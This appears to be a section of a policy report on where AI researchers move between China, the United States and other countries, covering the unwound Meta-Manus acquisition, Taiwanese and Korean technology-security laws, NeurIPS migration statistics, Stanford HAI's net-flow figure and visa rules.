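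Xiao Hong and colleagues built the early version of Manus at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company founded in 2022. They set up a Singapore company in 2023 and released Manus in March 2025. That spring the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round and took a board seat. In mid-2025 the headquarters and core team moved to Singapore.

Accounts differ on how many people relocated. Chambers relies on media reports that most of the China-based staff did, while *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) says the move involved layoffs in China. Chinese press reports at the time said about 40 of roughly 120 employees were transferred. By December the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

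On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The press put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion, though the companies never disclosed it. Fortune (2025) reported that Manus would also end its services and operations in China.

China's commerce ministry said on 8 January that it would assess the deal against rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfer and mergers. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and another founder, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to the *Financial Times*. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) mentions that the newspaper relied on three unnamed sources. The *Wall Street Journal* described the restriction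 as guidance instead of a formal exit ban, though the difference may have been slight for founders who lived in Singapore. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter.

On 27 April the commission's investment review office prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. The one-sentence decision gave no reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* notes that Beijing had never publicly used this review mechanism before.

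Meta then separated its operations from Manus and stopped sharing data with it, according to a Bloomberg report that Sophia relays. A group of investors including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG bought Manus back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the sale to Meta, did not take part. Manus deleted the data that some users had generated since the acquisition, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). On 1 September, Manus announced that it was formally independent again under its founding team.

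| Step | Rules behind it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Move to Singapore, mid-2025 | Probably access to foreign capital and looser rules on investment and data | Lawyers' inference about motives |
| Founders kept in China, March 2026 | Apparently foreign investment rules | Unnamed sources; no published order |
| Order to undo the sale, April 2026 | Security review of foreign investment | Published decision without reasons |
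| Sale back to investors, August 2026 | The same decision | Company statement; price from a source close to Manus |

Trade-secret law and non-competes don't explain any of these steps, because the company was moving its own technology and staff. Export rules may have mattered as a threat. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) argues that they probably contributed to the decision, because engineers had developed much of the technology in China. But officials never announced that Manus had broken an export rule, and Chambers treats only the investment review as a confirmed basis.

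The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order refers to the Manus "project" and not to a particular company. Chinese officials seem to have regarded the founders, the technology and the move to Singapore as parts of one Chinese business. The officials could not directly cancel a sale of Singapore shares. But the founders were in China, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, so both had reason to comply.

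It is less clear whether Manus's people returned to China. On 8 October its parent company said it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). In June Manus had reportedly considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, with the aim of listing in Hong Kong. *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) describes the company's attempt to find opportunities outside China as a failure. These reports don't show how many engineers still work in Singapore or whether Xiao and Ji may travel again.

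### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea have also made technical knowledge a matter of national security, though they rely much more on prosecution than on stopping people from leaving. Both governments wrote their laws with chips and other manufacturing in mind, not language models. The closest parallel to a frontier AI developer is a chip engineer who knows how to make a new process work, because much of what both know is hard to write down.

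| | China | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology protected | Listed technologies, and AI work that officials reportedly consider strategic | "Core key technologies", 22 on the first list in December 2023 | "National core technologies", more than 70, including chips, displays and batteries |
| Permission to travel | Reportedly for selected AI staff, for any trip abroad | For people on core key projects with substantial government funding, for trips to mainland China | No general requirement |
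| Prison for sending secrets abroad | Up to 5 years, or more in serious cases | 5 to 12 years if for a foreign or Chinese body; 3 to 10 if for use abroad | At least 3 years for a national core technology |

Taiwan adopted its rules in 2022 by amending its National Security Act and the law on relations with mainland China. People who do certain government-funded work need permission to travel to the mainland, both during that work and for three years after leaving it. Those who go without permission face a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million. An engineer whose research TSMC funds entirely can travel to Shanghai without permission, and even a government-funded engineer can move to California.

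In August 2025 prosecutors brought the first case under the core-technology provisions, charging three former TSMC engineers over secrets about the company's two-nanometre process. The case did not involve China. One of the engineers had lawfully changed jobs within Taiwan, joining the local arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker. That engineer allegedly got information from former colleagues to help the new employer win orders from TSMC. Prosecutors asked for up to 14 years in prison.

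South Korea's main statute, the industrial technology law, dates from 2006. An amendment in force since July 2025 raised the maximum fine for leaking a national core technology abroad to 6.5 billion won. It also made convictions easier, since prosecutors now have to prove only that the accused knew the technology would go abroad, not that this was their purpose. The statute also lets the government intervene when foreigners want to buy a company that holds such technology, so a Korean company in Manus's position could have met a similar obstacle.

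A second Korean law, in force since August 2022, comes closer to controlling careers. Under it, a company in a strategic industry can designate key specialists and agree with them on limits to working for foreign competitors. If a specialist consents, the company can also ask the government for records of that person's trips abroad. The law uses employment contracts for security, much as the Australian Institute of International Affairs proposed for publicly funded talent in the West.

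Korean courts have punished leaks fairly severely. In February 2025 a Seoul trial court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT. Non-competes have been less effective. An engineer left the chipmaker SK hynix for its American rival Micron despite a two-year non-compete, which had only about five months left when a court enforced it in early 2024. Engineers who take files to China therefore risk a much heavier penalty than those who join a rival in an allied country, who may lose only a few months of work.

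There is little evidence that either country's laws changed how many engineers leave. In 2019, before the new rules, a Taiwanese business magazine estimated that more than 3,000 chip engineers had gone to China. From late 2020 to 2025, Taiwan's Investigation Bureau looked into more than 100 cases of suspected illegal recruitment by Chinese companies. South Korean police counted 27 cases of technology leaking abroad in 2024, most of them to China. Both case counts measure enforcement, so they can rise because more people leave or because investigators work harder.

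A simple comparison of Taiwan before and after 2022 would not settle the matter either, because China's borders were nearly closed until January 2023, and in October 2022 the United States restricted advanced chipmaking in China, which made some jobs there less attractive. A study would need to compare engineers on core key projects with similar engineers outside them, and nobody seems to have published such a study.

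### Whether limits on leaving protect technology

Beijing's case for restricting departures is that no later remedy works as well. A Chinese company can't easily enforce a judgment in California, and no court can make a person forget what they know. If a few dozen people understand why a training method works, losing five of them to one rival could give that rival the results of years of experiments. The Chambers analysis adds the complaint that it is unfair for founders to build a product with China's data, cheap technical labour and electricity, and then sell it to a large American company.

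But travel limits protect less than this suggests. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish papers and release model weights for anyone to download, so rivals can learn much without hiring anybody. A developer in Hangzhou can also share knowledge abroad through remote work and video calls. Travel limits also hinder workers from taking their general skills and knowledge abroad, even though China's own trade-secret regulations leave these to the worker.

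Critics predict that the controls will drive talent away. Damien Ma of the research centre Carnegie China says that for keeping talent, "carrots are more important than sticks" (Nusca 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). The Australian institute's essay warns scientists that returning to China can mean losing the freedom to leave again.

China's limits on leaving should be most likely to deter the researchers whom Beijing most wants to return. Suppose a Chinese researcher in California has an offer from Beijing that is worth $300,000 more than staying, after moving costs. If being unable to leave later would cost the researcher $1.5 million, the offer is worth taking only if the chance of that is below 20 percent. A little-known engineer can probably assume a much lower chance, but a famous one can't, because officials reportedly choose whom to restrict by their importance to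 national priorities.

China's limits on leaving give anyone there who might want to go abroad one day a reason to go early. A new graduate whom no official has noticed can still leave, but may need approval after five years of important work. The case of Manus, which left only after building its product in China, gives founders a similar reason to do their first research abroad. The limits matter little to people who never meant to leave, and they may be the majority at some Chinese laboratories.

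The evidence since May 2026 doesn't yet confirm the prediction. The published rules are only a few months old, and no count of departures or returns covers the period. The Next Web reported in May that several start-ups, including Moonshot AI, were even considering a move in the opposite direction, by reincorporating in mainland China after the Manus decision. Officials had also told Moonshot and others to refuse American capital unless they had clearance. But reincorporation changes where a company is registered and may not move its engineers.

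If the critics are right, the first sign should be fewer Chinese AI graduates returning from abroad, because people already outside China don't need permission to stay away. Comparing them with graduates in fields that the controls don't cover would help separate the effect of the controls from the effects of pay and visa rules. But this comparison is difficult because the criteria are unpublished, so a researcher choosing between Beijing and San Francisco can't be sure which fields the controls cover.

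## Where AI researchers have moved, and the other causes of their moves

Much of the evidence on where leading AI researchers go comes from the author lists of one conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). It is among the most selective in the field and accepted about one in five submitted papers in 2019. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, sampled 675 authors from that year and recorded where each had earned a first degree, done graduate work and found a job. It used the country of the first degree as a proxy for country of origin, so someone who grew up in Beijing but went to college in Ohio counts as American.

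Later counts that used the same method or followed the same people suggest that the pool is dividing mainly among people entering the field. Chinese researchers who already work in America mostly stay there, while a growing majority of those who take a first degree in China never leave.

### Researchers already in America

Of the 675 authors, 100 had a first degree from China and worked at an American institution in 2019. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) looked them up again six years later. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

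That is a loss of about 2.3 percent a year. Because the sample was only 100 people, the true share who stayed could plausibly be from 79 to 92 percent. All 100 had published at a top conference by 2019, so the figure covers established people but not anyone who arrived later. Each departure also counts equally in this figure, although the ten people who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took leading posts at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who started Moonshot AI.

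A much larger sample shows a similar pace of emigration. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) linked people who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 1980 and 2019 to their later papers. It counted someone as an emigrant once most of that person's papers had carried a foreign address for two years in a row. About 10 percent had left within five years of graduating and 25 percent within fifteen, and these rates have been fairly stable for decades. Among graduates with dissertations on AI, 20 to 30 percent had left within fifteen years.

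If a quarter of American-trained scientists leave within fifteen years, about 1.9 percent leave each year. The Chinese-origin AI researchers therefore seem to have left at close to the usual rate, even though 2019 to 2025 included a pandemic, the later part of the China Initiative and a steep decline in US-China relations. The sample of American-trained scientists also includes Americans, who seldom emigrate, so the usual rate for foreigners must be higher than 1.9 percent.

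The doctorate study follows only people with at least five papers, so graduates who join frontier AI laboratories that publish little can drop out of the data. Its fifteen-year rates also describe people who graduated in the 2000s, long before anyone trained a large language model. At most about a fifth of the recent emigrants went to China, since about half went to Asia and 40 percent of those who moved to East or South Asia went to China.

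### Researchers who never left China

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the count for the 2022 conference. The Economist applied the same method to 2025, using a random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors. In 2019, roughly a third of the authors with a first degree from a Chinese university worked in China. The share rose to 58 percent in 2022 and 68 percent in 2025.

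People who went abroad and came back account for little of this rise. According to The Economist, 12 percent of Chinese authors with a foreign graduate degree had returned by 2019, and 28 percent by 2025. But three-fifths of all Chinese authors in the 2025 group did their graduate study in China, so at most two-fifths went abroad for it. If the return rate had stayed at 12 percent, the share working in China would still have been about 62 percent. The higher return rate therefore explains about 6 points of the roughly 34-point rise, and the rest comes from people who never left.

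The 28 percent who returned and the 87 percent who stayed in America come from different groups, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Sheehan and Zhuang followed individuals who already had American posts. The Economist looked at everyone who published in 2025 with a graduate degree from any foreign country, including recent graduates who never took a job there. Counting conference authors also overstates returns, because graduates who go home to Chinese universities will probably keep publishing, while those who join secretive American laboratories may stop.

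The number of researchers can also grow while their share falls. The conference accepted 3.7 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, and Chinese graduates wrote more of them. The published shares allow an estimate of how many Chinese-origin authors worked in America each year. For 2022, the estimate uses the same project's figure that 38 percent of leading researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, as quoted in Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

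| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,290 |
| Authors with a Chinese first degree | 29% | 47% | 50% |
| Of these, working in China | About a third | 58% | 68% |
| Of these, working in America | 56% | About 34% (calculated) | About 22% (calculated) |
| Number working in America, 2019 = 100 (calculated) | 100 | About 190 | About 260 |

If the number of authors per paper did not change, as the last row assumes, the share of Chinese-origin authors who work in America fell by more than half, but the number who work there more than doubled. China has added a large home-grown group of researchers alongside the international pool. We can't tell from these figures whether the new authors are as good as the earlier ones, because a conference that accepts nearly four times as many papers no longer selects the same small top group.

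The Economist also found that 37 percent of the 2025 authors worked for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones. That five-point gap could be chance, because co-authors tend to work in the same country, which makes the sample of 4,000 people only about as informative as 600 people chosen independently. China's rise from 11 percent in 2019 is far too large to be chance. However, The Economist points out that Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion, while much of America's best talent works in laboratories that publish little. The conference counts are therefore a better guide to AI research in general than to frontier AI developers.

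Movement has slowed outside China too. MacroPolo reports that 42 percent of the 2022 authors worked outside their home country, down 13 points from 2019. China's growing share of authors accounts for part of the fall, since most Chinese authors stay at home. But among non-Chinese authors, the share working abroad still seems to have fallen, from about half to a little over two-fifths. Nearly all Indian authors worked abroad in 2019, but a fifth of those in the 2022 group had stayed in India. The pandemic probably contributed, because people who would have moved in 2020 or 2021 often couldn't.

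### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

The Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Among those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3 percent ended up in China. This is not a general return rate, because the study covered only researchers who wrote DeepSeek papers.

A sample chosen because its members worked for a Chinese company will contain mostly people who are in China. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers finish American doctorates, and 900 stay in America while 100 go home, ten of them to DeepSeek. A study of DeepSeek's authors would find that all ten went home, although the true return rate is 10 percent. Perhaps more surprisingly, nearly 30 percent of the internationally mobile DeepSeek authors in the actual data ended up outside China.

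The study is more useful for showing where DeepSeek's researchers trained. The Hoover Institution could trace the affiliations of 271 authors, and 145 of them had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had an American affiliation at some point, and they were the most cited group. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree. Both findings can be true, because an internship or a visiting post creates an affiliation without a degree. But the common description of DeepSeek as a team educated entirely in China, which the Brookings commentary repeated, is too strong for the company as a whole.

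### Stanford's 89 percent

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives a much more alarming figure. One of its main findings is that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to America has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone. Most readers would take this to mean that 11 researchers arrived in 2025 for every 100 who arrived in 2017.

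The chapter behind the claim instead charts net flow (arrivals minus departures) as a twelve-month rolling average. For the United States, the average peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. The chapter's text doesn't give the 2017 value, but if 26.0 is 89 percent lower, the 2017 value must have been about 236.

The unit is probably people per month. Every 2025 value on the chart is a whole number divided by 12 (India's −16.92, for example, is −203 divided by 12), which is what averaging twelve monthly counts would produce. If so, America gained about 312 people in 2025.

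| Year | Average net flow | People per year, if the average is monthly | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 236 | About 2,840 | Implied by the 89 percent fall |
| 2022 | 324.6 | About 3,900 | Published |
| 2024 | About 130 | About 1,560 | Implied by the 80 percent fall |
| 2025 | 26.0 | 312 | Published |

Stanford HAI puts the American pool in the same data at 220,520 people, so migration added about 0.14 percent to it in 2025. Even a gain the size of the 2022 peak would add less than 2 percent. The United States was still gaining more researchers than it lost, and more than any of the other 20 countries in the data.

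A fall in net flow does not show how many people arrived. The arrivals and departures in the next table are invented, but they match the calculated net gains.

| Invented case | Arrivals | Departures | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,000 | 2,160 | 2,840 |
| 2025, if only arrivals changed | 2,472 | 2,160 | 312 |
| 2025, if only departures changed | 5,000 | 4,688 | 312 |
| 2025, if both fell by 89 percent | 550 | 238 | 312 |

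All three versions of 2025 produce the 89 percent fall. Arrivals halve in one and don't change in another. In the third, arrivals fall by 89 percent, which is possible only if departures do too. That would mean people had almost stopped moving in either direction. These cases call for quite different policies, but the published figure doesn't show which one happened.

The data also leave out China. The data company Zeki, which supplied them, tracks 658,000 people in 21 countries, and China is not one of them. The 2025 net flows of those countries add up to almost exactly zero, which is what one would expect if the data covered only moves among the 21. An engineer who moves from Shanghai to Seattle, or back, probably doesn't appear in the figure at all. (Moves to and from China could also happen to cancel out, but that would be quite a coincidence.)

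The 89 percent figure seems to reflect mainly movement between India and the United States. Stanford HAI describes a large net outflow from India that shrank near the end of the period, while net flows for most other countries stayed close to zero. If the figure does mainly reflect that movement, it is a poor measure of a split between the United States and China, though it might be a good early sign of trouble with American visas.

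Late profile updates could exaggerate the most recent fall. According to Stanford HAI, Zeki assumes that anyone with an out-of-date career profile still lives at their last known residence. People often take months to update a profile after moving, so the last year of data will miss some moves in both directions. If the missing moves resemble the recorded ones, the 2025 gain is too small and will grow as people update their profiles. The decline since 2022 is probably real, since it began well before the final year, but the 80 percent fall within a single year is less certain.

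All of this is consistent with the high stay rate. Suppose 1,000 Chinese-origin researchers work in America and 2.3 percent leave each year, as in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample. After six years, 870 of the original group remain, however many others arrive. If 100 newcomers join each year and leave at the same rate, the total grows to about 1,440. If only 20 join, it falls to about 980. The stay rate can therefore hold at 87 percent while the next generation goes elsewhere, and the earlier study of Chinese doctoral students suggests the same pattern.

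### Joint papers and mixed laboratories

If the pool were dividing, joint work should fall too. The magazine WIRED analysed the papers at NeurIPS 2025 and found that about 3 percent had authors from both American and Chinese institutions, similar to the year before. Joint work is rare but doesn't seem to be collapsing, though two years of data can't show whether the share was once much higher.

The three percent figure also understates how much Chinese and American researchers work together, because it classifies them by employer. A paper by two Tsinghua graduates counts as joint work if one is at Stanford and the other is in Beijing, but not if both are at Stanford. About 35 percent of the 2025 authors at American institutions had a first degree from a Chinese university, as many as had one from an American university. Much of the collaboration between people from the two countries takes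 place at American institutions, and would end if Chinese students stopped coming.

American frontier developers were evidently still hiring Chinese researchers in 2025. The Economist examined 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, though the list included marketing and design staff. According to a leaked list, half of the researchers on Meta's "superintelligence" team were from China. More worryingly, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to institutions in China.

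When scientists leave a country, their work still reaches it. Shvadron and colleagues counted patent citations to the papers of American-trained emigrants, grouped by the patent owner's country. The United States' share was about 70 percent for papers from before the move and 50 percent for later papers. The new country's share rose from 2 to 10 percent. But these figures cover published science. A training method that a laboratory keeps secret can't spread through citations, and the most capable models now come from companies that publish little about how they train them.

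### Pay, computing power and better laboratories in China

Higher pay helps explain why so many researchers stay in America. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making a rival look desperate, but the best-known researchers do earn millions. The Chinese government's Qiming Plan, which aims to bring scientists home, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), along with research grants and help with housing, according to The Economist. That might attract an assistant professor, but it would not tempt a senior engineer at Google. Chinese companies can pay more than the state does.

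America also has much better access to the most advanced chips, according to Sheehan and Zhuang, an advantage that Washington's export controls are meant to preserve. Access to computing power can affect job choices even within China. A Chinese student at Princeton told Nikkei Asia of a rumour that Microsoft's staff in Beijing couldn't use the same cloud services as their American colleagues. "If so, it makes more sense to go to Chinese companies right away," the student said.

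Fewer Chinese researchers are leaving for America, even though it offers better pay and better access to chips. The reason seems to be that the opportunities in China have improved. Ten years ago China had few places where anyone could work at the front of the field. By 2025 Tsinghua was the most common affiliation among NeurIPS authors, ahead of Google. ByteDance and other Chinese companies were recruiting at the conference in San Diego that year. The Princeton student, who was considering a job at ByteDance, said, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too."

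Chinese laboratories can keep a researcher at home without matching American ones, as long as the remaining advantage of an American job is worth less to the researcher than the cost of moving. In the earlier model of a researcher's choice, a Chinese graduate who values an American job at $300,000 more than the best one at home, and puts the cost of moving at $200,000, will go. If the job at home improves by $150,000, the graduate will stay, even though the American job is still better. When many researchers are close to indifferent between going and staying, a small change in the relative quality of the jobs can keep a lot of them at home.

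### Visas and the $100,000 fee

From 2018 American officials restricted student visas for some Chinese applicants and discussed banning Chinese students altogether. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in visa renewals that left students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. In 2025 the Trump administration tightened the rules again and began revoking the visas of some Chinese students. Travel is also harder. Six years after the pandemic began, the number of daily flights between the United States and China was still below 30 percent of its pre-pandemic level.

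On 19 September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the United States. The requirement was initially set to last one year. Immigration officials said a month later that the fee did not apply to someone already in the country who was changing status, such as a student taking a first job.

The fee is modest for a frontier laboratory. Spread over a three-year visa, it comes to about $33,000 a year, far less than the difference between two competing offers to a senior researcher. Senior researchers can also often get an O-1 visa, for extraordinary ability, which does not carry the fee. A university hiring a postdoctoral researcher on $65,000, or a start-up with a year's money in the bank, would find the fee much harder to afford. It therefore mainly keeps out people who are not yet well known, some of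 whom would have joined a frontier laboratory later. It also makes an American degree more valuable as a way into the country, for those who can get a student visa.

Indians receive roughly 70 percent of H-1B approvals, so the fee should affect movement from India most. But it can't have caused much of the fall that Stanford HAI reported. The fee took effect in late September 2025, after net flow had been declining for about three years, and employers had already filed most of the petitions from that year's H-1B lottery. Its effect should appear in figures for 2026.

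Researchers have directly tested the effects of visa rules across national borders, but not those of private law. In 2023 China began letting citizens of France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Malaysia enter without a visa for short stays, and it later added other countries. In *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration*, Cai, Liu and Wang (2025) compared countries that gained visa-free entry at different times with countries that had not gained it. They found that visa-free entry significantly increased the number of papers that Chinese and foreign scientists wrote together, apparently because more people travelled. The effect was smaller where conferences had already brought researchers together.

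This is good evidence that small obstacles to travel affect joint work, although China may have chosen countries with which relations were already improving. The study covers all fields of science, and it looks at visits of a couple of weeks rather than emigration. On longer stays, Shvadron and colleagues cite earlier research, including Kahn and MacGarvie's work on delays in permanent residency, as evidence that immigration policy strongly affects whether foreign graduates remain in America.

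### The reasons researchers give

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is the best survey of AI researchers' own reasons for moving, though it is several years old. It covered 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or a similar conference. It is the source of the list of motives that the Australian Institute of International Affairs cites, in which professional opportunities come first. Just under half of respondents considered a country's immigration policies important, and about a quarter said immigration difficulties put them off. The United States was the most popular destination, ahead of Britain, Canada, Switzerland and France.

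The researchers answered the survey in late 2019, before the pandemic and before Chinese companies had strong language models. Many were academics, who rarely sign non-competes. The survey's list of reasons had no separate entry for employment or trade-secret law, so it can't show how respondents would have ranked either.

More recently, The Economist interviewed Chinese researchers early in their careers who had gone home or moved back and forth. Some still thought America had the stronger research environment, and some complained of long hours at Chinese companies, but on balance a strong job market, interesting work and being near family mattered more. Family is hard to measure, but it probably decides many moves that look like responses to policy. A researcher with ageing parents in China, for example, may mention visas to a journalist because they are easier to talk about.

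One doctoral student in Texas told Nikkei Asia that about 70 percent of the AI researchers around them stayed in America and 30 percent went back. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that new graduates return more often than the established researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed. None of the people quoted in either article mentioned a non-compete or a fear of being sued, but most were students or had just started work and had little reason to mention them.

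### Whether law fits the timing

The share of Chinese authors working in China rose by about 24 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and by another 10 points between 2022 and 2025. Many of the 2022 authors had chosen a graduate school several years earlier, so much of what kept them in China must have been present by about 2020.

| Possible cause | When it changed | Could it explain the rise by 2022? |
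|---|---|---|
| Non-compete law in California and China | California's ban dates from 1872, China's present rules from 2008 | No, because neither changed much in the period |
| Chinese trade-secret law | Stronger civil rules in 2019; the overseas offence in 2021 | Hardly, because students hold no employer's secrets |
| American visa limits and suspicion of Chinese scientists | From 2018 | Partly |
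| Pandemic travel restrictions | 2020 to early 2023 | Partly |
| Better Chinese universities and laboratories | Gradually, over more than a decade | Yes, probably the largest part |
| American controls on advanced chips | From October 2022 | No, too late, and they make Chinese jobs less attractive |
| Chinese travel approval for staff of private AI companies | Reported in 2026 | No, too late |
| The H-1B fee | September 2025 | No, too late |

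Private law explains the division of researchers poorly, because most of it happens when people choose a graduate school, before they have signed a non-compete or learned an employer's secrets. Law could still affect that choice if students looked far enough ahead to prefer a country where they could change jobs freely. But California has offered that freedom throughout, and strengthened it in January 2024 by refusing to recognise non-competes signed elsewhere. America's net gain of researchers then fell, at least among the countries in Zeki's data. Britain, where courts enforce reasonable non-competes, had the second-largest net gain in 2025, of about 60 people if the published average is monthly. These comparisons are crude, and visas could easily have hidden a benefit from California's law, but they don't support the idea that private law is driving the change.

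Trade-secret and employment law is more likely to matter to established researchers. Many of Sheehan and Zhuang's 87 researchers moved from universities to companies after 2019, and those in California could then change employers without leaving the country, which may have helped keep them in the United States. But American-trained scientists have left the country at much the same rate for decades, through many changes in state law, though most of them work in fields where non-competes matter less.

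### The missing data

No public dataset seems to isolate the effect of trade-secret or employment law on where AI researchers live. The conference counts record a person's university and employer but not their contract terms. Zeki's data follow careers in more detail, but the published version treats the United States as one place, so a move from London to Boston looks the same as a move from London to San Francisco, even though the law on non-competes differs sharply between those two cities. The doctorate study shows when a scientist left America, but not whether an employer had threatened to sue.

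Someone with access to the underlying career records could still test whether California's 2024 law attracts researchers who want to escape non-competes. Researchers who come to America from foreign companies have often signed non-competes, while those from foreign universities rarely have. Both groups need visas and can see what Californian laboratories pay. If the law has this effect, the share of company researchers who choose California over other states should have risen after January 2024, relative to the share of university researchers who do. Pay could still distort this comparison, because Californian laboratories were bidding especially hard for people with industrial experience in those years. Comparing arrivals from countries that enforce non-competes with arrivals from countries that seldom do would help remove that effect.

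The main difficulty in detecting an effect of non-compete law would be the small number of people involved. Even at its peak, America's net gain in Zeki's data was probably about 3,900 people a year, across every kind of AI work from medical imaging to robotics. Gross arrivals must have been higher, but few of those people can have been training frontier models under a non-compete that a foreign court would enforce. In Michigan, a complete reversal of the law led about 15 more inventors to move for every 10,000 patents. An effect of that size among a few thousand arrivals would be a handful of people a year, too few for a statistical test to detect.
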